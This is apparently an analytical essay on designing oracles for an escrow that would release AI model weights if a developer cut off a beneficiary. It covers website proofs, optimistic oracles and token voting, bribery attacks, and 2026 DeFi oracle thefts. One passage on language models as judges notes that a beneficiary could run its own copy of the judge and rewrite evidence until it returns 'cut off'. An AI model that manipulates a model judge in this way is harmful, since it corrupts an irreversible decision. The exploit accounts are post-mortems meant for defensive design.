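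*DECO* (2019) needs no special hardware and no cooperation from the website. It splits the browser's side of the connection between a prover, who wants to show what the site said, and a verifier, who wants to be sure. Each holds only a share of the key that authenticates messages, so the prover cannot forge a reply alone. The verifier hands over its share only after the prover has received the real reply and committed to it, when the share can no longer help with a forgery. The prover can then reveal part of the page or prove a statement about it while keeping the rest secret.

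TLSNotary (2025) dates the first release of its protocol to June 2014, five years before DECO. The current version also splits the session keys, and a third party, the notary, can take the verifier's place and sign an attestation for others to use. The project has since released a first beta. The protocol also has a faster mode in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic instead of helping to compute it. For more speed, Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks to isolated hardware at Amazon, which cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one, according to TLSNotary. TLSNotary argues against the move and admits it is not neutral. Peer's new set-up resembles Town Crier's but requires trust in a different chip and vendor.

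These proofs are convincing only to those who trust the verifier that witnessed the session (TLSNotary, *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, 2026). An escrow contract cannot take part in a TLS session, so it has to rely on signatures from notaries, who are in effect another group of reporters. If attestations from several notaries are required, a forgery succeeds only if all of them collude (TLSNotary, 2023). But if the contract needs every notary's signature, any one of them can block a release by refusing to sign.

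If the notaries are honest, the proof shows that a given server sent a given text at a given time. It could show, for instance, that Anthropic's website displayed a certain statement on the evening of 12 June. It does not show that the statement was true, that the company and not an intruder wrote it, or that visitors from other countries saw the same page. A company can remove the need for notaries by signing its statements with its own key, as Eskandari and colleagues note, but it will do so only if it wants outsiders to have proof.

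Such a proof may be most useful for a model like Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could test. A partner that lost access could prove, without revealing its password, that the provider's server had answered its account with "access revoked". The partner could not fake that message, but it could get the server to send it by breaking the terms of service or letting its subscription lapse. If the server did not respond at all, the partner would have no session to prove.

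IPTF, which publishes privacy guidance on Ethereum's website, noted in April 2026 that split-key tools supported only TLS 1.2 or a limited part of its successor, TLS 1.3. A web page redesign can also break the program that extracts the page's text. Several redesigns are likely during a ten-year escrow, so someone would need the authority to update the program.

### Propose, wait, dispute

An optimistic oracle skips the reporting network and lets anyone answer, on the assumption that someone will object to a wrong answer. UMA operates the best-known one, and Polymarket, a large prediction market, uses it to settle bets. A request to UMA contains instructions for deciding the question, a reward and the size of a deposit. Someone proposes an answer and puts down the deposit. During the challenge window, anyone else can dispute the answer by putting down an equal deposit. If nobody does, the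 answer stands, and the proposer collects the reward and gets the deposit back. Otherwise, holders of UMA's token vote, and the losing side forfeits its deposit, part of which goes to the winner. The creator of each request can set the deposit and the length of the window, which is typically between two hours and two days.

Disputes are rare. According to UMA's documentation, 99.8% of requests never reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, about 1%. This is higher than the 0.2% of requests that reach a vote, presumably in part because a first dispute on Polymarket only resets the question so that people can propose again, while a later one can lead to a vote. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of disputes concerned proposals made too early.

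Disputes would be more common with an escrow than with most bets, where few people gain from disputing a correct answer. The developer of escrowed weights always gains from disputing a report of a cutoff, because it may win the vote and will at least delay the key's release. Suppose the deposit is $1 million and the developer would lose $1 billion if the key came out. A dispute is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is above roughly 0.1%. Nearly every proposed cutoff would therefore go to a vote, even though the vote was designed as a backstop.

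The developer would also have to watch the contract for years, because a report that nobody challenges is accepted as true. A challenge window of two hours, or even two days, seems reckless when the release cannot be undone. The clause already imposes a wait of weeks before release, so the challenge window could run during that wait without delaying release further.

UMA has also become less open than the basic design. OpenZeppelin, a smart contract auditor, describes a managed version that restricts who may propose and finalise results, using lists of approved proposers. Polymarket's newer contracts use this version. The designers of an escrow that used it would need to know who keeps those lists, since a missing approval could stop a justified release.

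The rules of a question can also change after it opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications by the creators of Polymarket questions, most of them issued after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications are sensible for a badly worded bet, but in an escrow, whoever can issue them could decide during a crisis that a suspension "pending review" is not a cutoff.

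### Why token holders would vote honestly

UMA's voters stake tokens, locking them up as a deposit. They have 24 hours to commit to a secret vote and another 24 to reveal it. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Voters in the minority, and those who did not vote, lose a small part of their stake to the majority.

This process relies on an argument about coordination that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, because it never compares the votes with reality. Two people who have to meet in a city but cannot talk will both go to the most obvious place. Voters who cannot see each other's votes also need an obvious answer to converge on, and the truth is usually the most obvious one.

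Suppose a voter gains *r* by siding with the majority and loses *s* otherwise, and believes that "yes" will win with probability *q*. Voting "yes" is worth *qr* − (1 − *q*)*s* on average, and voting "no" is worth (1 − *q*)*r* − *qs*. The difference is (2*q* − 1)(*r* + *s*), so "yes" is the better vote whenever *q* is above one half. Whether the event happened affects the decision only through *q*, which depends on how the voter expects others to vote.

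Honest voting pays when voters expect each other to be honest, but a false answer pays just as well if they all expect the others to back it. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) concludes that such an oracle creates truth instead of transferring it. The argument for expecting honest votes is strongest for questions like who won a match, where one answer stands out. It is weaker for whether Mythos 5 was "restored" on 1 July, when honest voters might have split. It also doesn't account for voters who have a financial stake in the result or have taken bribes.

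Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that UMA's penalty for a missed vote does not depend on how hard the question is. They propose basing each dispute's reward on the cost of checking its evidence. In a simulation with past Polymarket disputes, using mid-range assumptions about that cost, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the questions their system accepted. An escrow could easily pay more, but higher rewards would not help if the evidence were secret. According to UMA's documentation, voters can settle real-world events only where they can check public, credible evidence themselves, and a private suspension of one foreign ministry's account might leave no such evidence.

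### Named arbitrators

A developer that is hesitant to let anonymous token holders decide about its weights can replace the vote and keep the rest of the procedure. The third version of UMA's oracle lets users substitute their own method of settling disputes and restrict who may propose and dispute (OpenZeppelin, 2023). The substitute could be a panel like the seven-person one that would have suited the June suspension. Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market, goes further by having its own staff decide every question from sources named in advance, with an Outcome Review Committee for ambiguous ones.

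Liu and colleagues prefer two layers. Token holders vote first, and anyone who thinks the result is wrong can put down a deposit and ask a trusted reviewer to check it. If the reviewer finds the result false, those who voted for it lose their stakes, which compensate the users they harmed. This spares the reviewer most routine work, but an escrow would gain little from that, since it may face only one real question in ten years and the losing side would always ask for a review. Compensation also would not take back a released key, so an escrow might as well go straight to the review panel.

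Using a panel means giving up the claim that no particular person decides, but both sides then know who decides, what their mandate is, and which country's courts have jurisdiction over them.

### Language models as judges

Language models can read the evidence in seconds for less than a cent, and several teams have tested them as judges. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested a system built on GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from large Polymarket markets. The system got 89.3% right overall, with 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. Many of its mistakes involved time, such as miscounting events within a month or misjudging which of two events came first. A clause that requires 60 days without access out of any 75 depends on this kind of counting, which an ordinary program should do instead.

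Disputed questions are a better test. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information that was public before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result in 89.6% of cases. Because the study measured agreement with UMA, a model that was right when UMA was wrong was marked wrong. The models were poor at predicting from a question's wording whether people would dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a model probably cannot certify in advance that an escrow clause's wording will not lead to a dispute.

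Using several models adds little accuracy when they make the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving each the same evidence. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. The vote fell short of this because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. When the models debated, accuracy dropped to about 76%, because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models gave confidently.

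Unanimous and confident verdicts were much more accurate. They covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.9% of the time, so Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. About one in fifty of these verdicts was still wrong, which is too many for an irreversible release. Every set-up scored below 67% on questions about companies, perhaps the category closest to an AI cutoff, though there were only 50 such questions.

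All these tests used models that were well behind the best by December 2026, and current ones would very likely do better. But even if the judge is more accurate on average, a beneficiary who knows which model it is can run its own copy and rewrite its evidence until the copy returns "cut off". The judge may also become unavailable along with the model it is judging. A judge built on Fable 5 would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June, so the reporters would need a model whose weights they hold.

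### Which design suits which trigger

| Trigger | Suitable design | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated probe | Reporting network, with 21 of 31 votes and several kinds of source | The provider recognises the test accounts |
| Provider's statement | Website proof witnessed by several notaries, or the provider's own signature | The provider words it vaguely or says nothing |
| Official notice | Website proof from the government's site | The government never publishes the notice |
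| Judgement on all the evidence | Optimistic proposal, with a named panel for disputes | The panel is slow, frightened or bribed |

Automatic designs are good at answering narrow questions, such as whether a server stopped responding to 31 accounts or whether a sentence appeared on a website. Deciding whether such facts amount to a cutoff under the clause requires judgement about safety recalls, successor models and alleged breaches of contract. On the evidence so far, neither token holders nor language models are reliable enough to make that judgement alone. For a frontier model, the most defensible arrangement is probably a named panel that uses probes and website proofs as evidence, and perhaps a language model to draft a first opinion.

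The members of such a panel can sign their verdict directly, so the on-chain contract needs only their public keys and a rule for counting signatures, such as requiring twelve out of fifteen.

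## Oracle failures and what each one shows

No oracle has yet reported the cutoff of an AI model, so the evidence on how oracles fail comes from finance and betting. That evidence is plentiful because thefts from smart contracts are recorded on public ledgers and the victims usually publish an account of what failed.

*Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (Albert, 2026) tallies losses up to 23 July in decentralised finance (DeFi), which is lending and trading through smart contracts. The article promotes a trading system that needs no oracle, and it counts failures of almost any outside service that a smart contract relies on. But its figures for KelpDAO, Ostium and YieldBlox agree with more direct accounts. The table sorts the article's 2026 cases by the part that failed.

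| What failed | Cases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplied to a verifier | KelpDAO | $292 million |
| Control over the settings | Drift | $285 million |
| Signing of reports | Ostium | $24 million |
| Market price behind the report | YieldBlox, Makina | $14 million |
| Check on signatures | Bonzo | $9 million |
| Other | Summer.fi, Balance Coin | $7 million |

KelpDAO and Drift account for more than 90% of the total losses, so the table is weak evidence of how often each part fails. Still, the best-known oracle attack, pushing up a price and borrowing against it, caused only about 2% of the losses, and it matters least for an escrow.

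### Distorted market prices

A lending contract accepts one token as collateral for a loan of another, and an oracle supplies the collateral's price. A borrower who can inflate that price can borrow more than the collateral is worth and not repay the loan.

Avraham Eisenberg did this to Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform, in October 2022. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to raise the price of the platform's own token and borrowed about $110 million against contracts tied to it.

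On 20 January 2026 an attacker took 1,299 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $4.13 million, from a trading pool linked to the platform Makina, according to CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis*. The attacker borrowed $280 million, by Albert's figure, through a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to briefly distort the balances from which Makina calculated a share price, and traded at the false price before repaying the loan.

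The attack on YieldBlox, a lending pool on the blockchain Stellar, was much cheaper. The pool accepted USTRY, a token backed by US government debt and worth about $1.05. Its oracle used the volume-weighted average price of trades on one exchange over five minutes. On 22 February 2026, the only professional trader in USTRY had withdrawn, and nobody had traded it for 15 minutes. The attacker then bought 0.05 USTRY at about $106.70 per token, according to Halborn, a security firm. That trade, worth about $5, set the average. The attacker then borrowed everything in the pool, about $10.2 million.

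Halborn concludes that the oracle worked as designed, since it correctly averaged the trades it could see. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* draws the line elsewhere. It calls a case market manipulation if someone distorts an asset's price across the whole market, and an oracle exploit if the oracle relies on a few thin markets and so misses the true price. By that standard Reflector, the oracle that YieldBlox used, failed. (Chainlink sells feeds that cover many markets, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction.)

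The classification hardly matters for an escrow, because a cutoff can't be bought in small amounts and has no price to manipulate, and the contract does not pay out thousands of times a day on small changes in a number. The nearest equivalent to price manipulation is a beneficiary blocking its own connection to make a probe fail.

The YieldBlox pool had a safeguard that rejected any price more than 10% away from the previous one. According to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*, it did nothing because the false price persisted through two consecutive updates. The safeguard compared the second with the first and found no difference. A rule that counts a probe's failure only when it happens twice in a row has the same weakness, because repeated readings filter out short faults but not one that someone deliberately sustains.

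The legal outcome of the Mango case also matters to anyone who plans to rely on code alone. A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. DL News reports that he rejected the wire fraud conviction because Mango had no terms of service, its "borrow" button did not oblige anyone to repay, and the platform had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Mango's design was no defence for Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, which the court judged by their effect on the wider market.

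Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. The appeal appears to be undecided. If the ruling stands, a beneficiary that tricked an escrow's oracle could argue that it had only used the contract as written. A developer would be wise to get a signed promise, outside the blockchain, that the beneficiary will submit only true evidence and will not itself cause the cutoff.

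### Valid signatures on false reports

Ostium, a platform for leveraged trading, lost 23.75 million USDC (a digital dollar) on 15 July 2026, though early estimates were nearer $18 million. Its contracts required only one approved signer's signature to accept a price report. According to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), which summarises the company's post-mortem, an attacker got into the systems that supplied these reports and submitted false bitcoin prices. The attacker first made a profit of about 898 USDC on a 100 USDC trial, then opened and closed much larger trades at invented prices. The theft took about five minutes.

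QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) found no bug in the contracts. According to the report, Ostium had not disclosed by 21 July whether the attacker had copied a signing key or broken into a server that used one. The difference matters less than it seems, because even if a company keeps its key in a device that never reveals it, an intruder can still send that device a false statement to sign.

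QuillAudits recommends two main remedies, rejecting values that are far from the last one and requiring several independent signatures. The first works for a bitcoin price but not for an escrow, because every true report of a cutoff would also be a sudden change. The second does work for a yes-or-no question. With 31 reporters and one required signature, an intruder has 31 chances to find a badly run office. With 21 required signatures, the intruder must break into 21 offices, or into something that 21 of them share. Albert adds that the false reports carried future dates. A contract could include a simple check that compares a report's date with the blockchain's clock.

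Ostium lost money within seconds of each false report, while an escrow clause with a waiting period gives honest reporters weeks to notice that someone has signed in their name. The delay only helps if they are watching and the contract lets them cancel the report.

Two other cases from Albert's list involve the rules around signatures. In July 2026 the lending platform Bonzo lost about $9 million because a contract from the oracle company Supra accepted a price update whose signature was all zeros, from an attacker who had no key. In April, attackers gained privileged control of the trading platform Drift, approved a worthless token as collateral and priced it through their own oracle. They deposited 500 million of these tokens and withdrew $285 million in real assets. Attackers could take over an escrow's list of reporters in the same way.

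### A false message between blockchains

The theft from KelpDAO on 18 April is the largest well-documented case of 2026 in which a verifier accepted false data. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and operates a bridge that lets users move it between blockchains. The bridge releases tokens on one chain after the same number have been removed from circulation on another. Neither chain can read the other's records, so the bridge needs a verifier, in effect an oracle that reports on a blockchain instead of on a website or a government. KelpDAO used a verifier run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the bridge's messaging system.

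LayerZero Labs (2026) reconstructs the attack. On 6 March someone tricked one of its developers into downloading malicious code, which gave the attacker access to the company's cloud systems. The attacker began exploring those systems on 30 March, and between 16 and 18 April altered the programs on two servers that the verifier used to read the state of the other chain. The verifier also read from an outside provider. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attacker flooded that provider with traffic until it stopped answering, and the verifier fell back on the two altered servers. At 17:35 the verifier signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

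The verifier used its real keys to sign the data its servers supplied, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key. LayerZero describes such a verifier as collecting signatures from a group of signing servers, but one company ran them all and they read from the same sources. Sharing a source is also why 31 reporters that rely on one website are no safer than a single reporter.

The altered servers also gave correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools and false ones to the verifier, so the company's checks showed nothing wrong. An escrow's test accounts would likewise fail to detect false answers if the provider recognised the accounts.

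When one source stopped responding, the verifier fell back on the rest, so the attacker could choose the verifier's sources by blocking the honest one. Many systems use this fallback because users want their transfers within minutes. An escrow could instead stop the count until the missing source returned. An attacker could then delay a justified release by flooding a source with traffic, but such an attack is conspicuous and hard to keep up for weeks.

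The parties disagree about who was at fault. LayerZero's report says that KelpDAO had required two verifiers and later changed the setting to one. OpenZeppelin replies, in effect, that single-verifier settings were common and appeared in default reference materials. In May, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. It now refuses to sign as the only verifier. Each of an escrow's reporters could likewise decline to take part in any contract that would release a key on its report alone.

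The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence. A government therefore spent six weeks inside one company's systems to get a single false message signed. Attackers would presumably be at least as patient in trying to obtain the weights of a frontier model.

### A wrong setting

Moonwell, another lending platform, was left with $1.78 million in bad debt on 15 February 2026, although nobody had attacked its oracle. The platform accepts cbETH, a token that represents ETH held at the exchange Coinbase and was worth about $2,200 at the time. To price cbETH in dollars, a contract has to multiply its price in ETH, about 1.12, by the dollar price of ETH. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that a change made through Moonwell's governance process left out the multiplication, so the platform valued the token at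 $1.12. Automated traders repaid small debts and collected 1,096 cbETH of collateral. This was Moonwell's second such mistake in four months, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The earlier one, in November 2025, cost almost $3.7 million.

An escrow could have similar errors. A 60-day wait is 5,184,000 seconds. If the reporters' software gives times in milliseconds and the contract reads them as seconds, the wait ends after less than an hour and a half. The code could also swap "restored" and "suspended", or name a model version that the provider retired years ago.

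An error in a price oracle's settings shows up within minutes because people use the price constantly. An escrow contract may sit untouched for eight years and then run once, so without rehearsals it would be untested when it was needed. A sensible precaution is to rehearse the whole process every year, including slow parts such as the waiting period, using a copy of the contract and a worthless key. Rehearsals also show which reporters no longer respond.

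### Disputed wording and interested voters

The loudest complaints came from bets where people disagreed about what counted as a "yes". Polymarket settles most of its markets through UMA, where token holders vote on disputed answers. Three Polymarket disputes resemble those an escrow would face.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal had $7 million at stake. It settled as "yes" before there was any agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that a large holder of UMA tokens had cast enough votes to sway the result. Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds, according to cryptonewz (2025). The two governments signed a deal at the end of April,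 about a month after the payout.

It is unclear whether the large holder had also bet on the market, but token votes don't exclude people with money on the result. If voting tokens are sold on the open market, an escrow's developer and beneficiary would both have a strong reason to buy them, and the vote would measure how much each was willing to spend.

The second dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Traders had put more than $200 million through the market. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but UMA's voters settled on "no". The outfit was well documented on camera, but the market's rules did not define "suit", so better reporters or more sources would not have helped.

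The third followed the American raid of 3 January 2026, in which special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. The contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Quartz reports that the raid killed 75 people and that Polymarket ruled it was not an invasion. Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but Polymarket did not consider that enough. The odds fell below 5% after the ruling. Traders objected that the criteria were ambiguous, according to Brow, in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

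Polymarket's reading was defensible, but the word "intended" made the bet depend on a government's purpose, and governments state several purposes at once. An escrow clause that required a government to have intended to cut off the beneficiary would have the same flaw. People could argue for months about who intended the blanket shutdown of June 2026. It is much safer to define a cutoff by its effects, such as the number of days on which the beneficiary's requests went unanswered.

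The company running the market also interpreted the contract after the raid, when it was clear who would win under each reading. The parties to an escrow should settle as many hypothetical cases as they can before the deposit, while neither knows which side a given reading will favour. The dispute over Zelensky's jacket suggests that they will not foresee every case.

### Threats against a journalist

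On 10 March 2026, during a war between Israel and Iran, a missile hit open ground about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Nobody was hurt. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short item on the newspaper's live blog. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile did not count, so those who had bet "no" wanted the item to say that only fragments had fallen.

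*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how the gamblers pressed Fabian for a correction. Some sent polite emails asking for one. Someone circulated a screenshot of a forged reply in which Fabian agreed to make it. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist part of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Then a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 sent death threats, which included deadlines, details about Fabian's family, and the warning "They know who you are, you don't know who they are."

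Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian told an interviewer that he had at least considered changing the text. A more frightened reporter, or one with less editorial support, might have changed it.

This incident probably applies to an escrow more directly than any of the thefts do. If a release depended on press reports, as one would have in June, someone would have a reason to threaten or pay the journalists, and that person might work for an intelligence service. Members of a named panel would face the same risk.

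The forged screenshot shows that an attacker doesn't need to change the source if the people deciding will accept a fake copy. A website proof made when the story first appears would deal with forged copies and also preserve the original wording if someone later forced a change. But the panel couldn't ignore every correction, because some fix real errors, as when the website that wrongly reported Fable 5's return in June corrected itself four days later. A reasonable rule might be to accept a correction only if the journalist explains it and a second source supports it.

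### Frozen money and released keys

Victims of oracle failures sometimes get much of their money back. Eisenberg returned about $67 million to Mango within days, after negotiations and a vote of its token holders. Makina paused its operations and offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest, according to QuillAudits. YieldBlox's attacker ignored a similar offer, but the organisations that run Stellar's main validators (the computers that approve transactions) agreed to reject anything sent from the attacker's accounts. This trapped about 48 million units of Stellar's currency, worth $7.2 million by Halborn's estimate and $7.3 million by Blockaid's. Ostium's thief, however, was moving the proceeds through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, according to QuillAudits.

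The KelpDAO recovery was the most elaborate. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has an elected emergency committee called the Security Council. About three days after the theft, the council seized 30,766 ETH linked to it. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* values this at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the loss. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* notes that the council moved the money without the attackers' private keys. Companies also contributed to a fund for the victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* lists 30,000 ETH from Consensys and its founder Joseph Lubin, a 30,000 ETH loan from Mantle, and 5,000 ETH from LayerZero.

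On 1 May, lawyers for people who hold old terrorism judgments against North Korea served a notice that barred Arbitrum's token holders from moving the seized ETH. They argued that if North Korea had stolen the ETH, it was North Korean property and could go towards the unpaid judgments. A judge later let the token holders proceed with their vote but left open who would finally get the money, according to The Defiant. The token holders had to wait for a court even though they were scattered and had no head office. Key holders who had to release a key against a government's wishes could expect similar notices, probably sooner.

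None of the methods that recovered money would work on a released key. Validators could freeze Stellar's currency because it exists only as entries in a ledger they maintain, but a decryption key is a number and works even on a computer that has never been connected to a blockchain. A fund can repay robbed depositors because any ETH can replace what they lost, but no payment can make the weights secret again. Even a response as fast as that of Arbitrum's council would come too late, because in the three days before it acted, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have carried 32 copies of a one-terabyte model.

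An escrow therefore has to catch a false report before the release. Money On Chain, a project that issues digital coins, acted in time on 16 April 2026, two days before the KelpDAO theft. According to its *Panic Button Activation Incident Report*, it confirmed a critical flaw in its oracle and stopped creating and redeeming coins before anyone exploited the flaw. Nobody lost money, and people could still transfer their coins.

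In an escrow, whoever controls such a button can also block a justified release, and a developer with a billion dollars at stake would be tempted to press it. One option is to let any four of the panel's fifteen members order a 14-day pause instead. This adds little new power, since four members can already block a release. The pause would also work against stolen keys, because a member whose key someone has copied still has the original and can sign an objection. Lifting the pause should require new keys issued to the members in person, since the thief could otherwise use the copied keys to lift it.

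## What it costs to corrupt an oracle, and what the weights are worth

A pause only stops a false report that someone notices in time. Oracle designers prefer to make false reports unprofitable, and they usually test for this by comparing the cost of corruption with the profit from corruption. The cost is the least an attacker would have to spend or lose to get a false answer onto the blockchain, and the profit is what the attacker gains from that answer. The documentation for UMA, the optimistic oracle behind Polymarket, describes a procedure for measuring both and keeping the cost higher than the profit.

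### Deposits and votes

Many networks raise the cost of corruption by making reporters (voters, in UMA's case) stake deposits, usually in the network's own token. If a reporter breaks a rule, a contract confiscates some or all of the deposit, a penalty called slashing. Suppose 31 reporters each stake $1 million, a false report needs 21 of them, and anyone who signs one loses the whole deposit. An attacker then has to offer at least $21 million in bribes, which would deter someone who stood to gain $15 million but not $100 million.

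Slashing a reporter for lying, however, requires proof that the report was false, which the contract can't check by itself. Missing reports are much easier to detect. Chainlink began slashing in November 2023 with a single feed, the dollar price of ETH. If that feed goes more than three hours without a report, each of its operators loses 700 LINK, the network's token. The published rules include no penalty for a wrong price.

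Token voting avoids the problem by treating the majority's answer as the truth, so the cost of corruption is the price of enough votes. UMA's *Governance* says that buying the required 65% of the tokens will cost more than the attacker can gain. According to OpenZeppelin's (2020) audit of an early version, the oracle was meant to use its fees to buy tokens on the market whenever the cost no longer exceeded the gain, which would raise their price. The attacker's tokens would also lose value once people realised the vote was false. But an attacker who can bribe existing holders doesn't have to buy the tokens.

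### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The researcher Andrew Miller found a particularly cheap way to corrupt an oracle, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in a blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose seven people vote on whether a cutoff has happened. Those in the majority receive $10 each and the others receive nothing. No cutoff has happened, so the honest answer is "no". The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins.

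| | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| You vote "no" | $10 | $0 |
| You vote "yes" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "yes" pays better in both columns. If all seven voters see this, "yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing, because the bribe is due only if "no" wins. At worst, "no" wins by four votes to three and the attacker owes $33. The attacker has to convince the voters that it would pay, perhaps by locking $33 in a smart contract, but it gets that money back if the attack succeeds. UMA's secret ballots don't prevent this, because the attacker pays only after voters have revealed their votes.

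Voters who own tokens might refuse a bribe to protect the tokens' value. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that this restraint is weak among small blockchain miners, because one miner's decision barely changes an attack's chance of success and other people bear most of the damage. The same reasoning seems to apply to token voters. Suppose a successful attack would wipe out a holding worth $10,000, but the holder's vote changes the chance of success by only one in a thousand. Taking the bribe then costs the holder $10 on average, so a bribe of slightly more than $10 is enough. An attacker could bribe a thousand such holders for about $10,000, although together they stand to lose $10 million.

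### Appeals, counter-bribes and forks

One defense is to let a later vote decide who deserved the reward in an earlier one, so that an attacker has to corrupt the later vote too, and the one after that. Buterin finds this fragile, because an attacker who openly pays for one vote in the distant future gives voters in every earlier round a reason to cooperate with the attack.

Requiring larger deposits is a simpler defense. If each minority voter in the example also lost a $1,000 deposit, the bribe would have to exceed $1,010, and the attacker would need to show it had about $3,000 instead of $33. It would still spend nothing if the attack succeeded. Buterin suggests people may be comfortable assuming nobody has enough money to make such a promise credible, which is reasonable for a bet on a football match. Buterin also notes that Bitcoin-style mining has a similar weakness but has survived,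 perhaps because enough participants are honest for their own reasons.

Someone who wants the true answer can also promise voters a conditional payment. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that bidding wars between the two sides may make even the basic vote somewhat resistant to bribery. In the example, the developer could promise $11 to everyone who votes "no" if "yes" wins. Each voter would then prefer to be in the minority, and the result would be close to a coin toss. If the attacker raised its offer to $15, voters would be indifferent only if "yes" had a five-in-six chance of winning. An escrow has a rich party on each side, so a bidding war is likely, and its outcome would depend little on which answer is true.

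The prediction market Augur relies on a fork, in which its token splits into competing versions, one for each answer, and token holders have to choose one. According to *Augur* (2015), the versions that contradict reality become worthless, because nobody will bet in a market that they expect to settle wrongly. This punishes liars without requiring a majority vote on who lied. A fork would work less well for an escrow, because the key holders would have to decide which version to believe. If they believed a false version and released the key before it collapsed, the collapse would come too late to protect the weights.

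### Comparing the sums

Public figures can be used to calculate a cost of corruption. In early December 2026, DefiLlama's *Chainlink (LINK)* showed stakes worth $317 million, at a price of $7.37 per LINK. Contracts that depended on Chainlink held $26.0 billion, so the stakes covered about 1.2% of the potential loss from a complete failure. The operators' reputations and future income presumably provide most of the remaining protection. On 4 December, CoinMarketCap's *UMA price* valued all circulating UMA tokens at $18.9 million, so 65% of them would cost $12.3 million at that day's price.

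The value of the weights is harder to estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training cost estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. By these estimates, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The table uses $500 million as a round figure in that range. It also uses a broader figure of $5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models.

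| Possible cost of corruption | Amount | Compared with $500 million | Compared with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staked LINK | $317 million | 63% | 6% |
| The most LINK that operators may stake in total | $30 million | 6% | 0.6% |
| Slashing 31 operators by 700 LINK each | $160,000 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 65% of UMA tokens | $12.3 million | 2.5% | 0.25% |

None of these amounts reaches even the lower value of the weights, and the largest is the most misleading. At launch, people could stake up to 45 million LINK, but Chainlink's rules reserved 40.875 million of that for members of the public, whose deposits the contract can't slash. The dollar value of a stake also depends on the price of LINK, which had fallen by 33% in the month since early November, so the same deposits provided a third less security. On the other hand, the table leaves out the business an operator would lose if customers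 learned it had lied.

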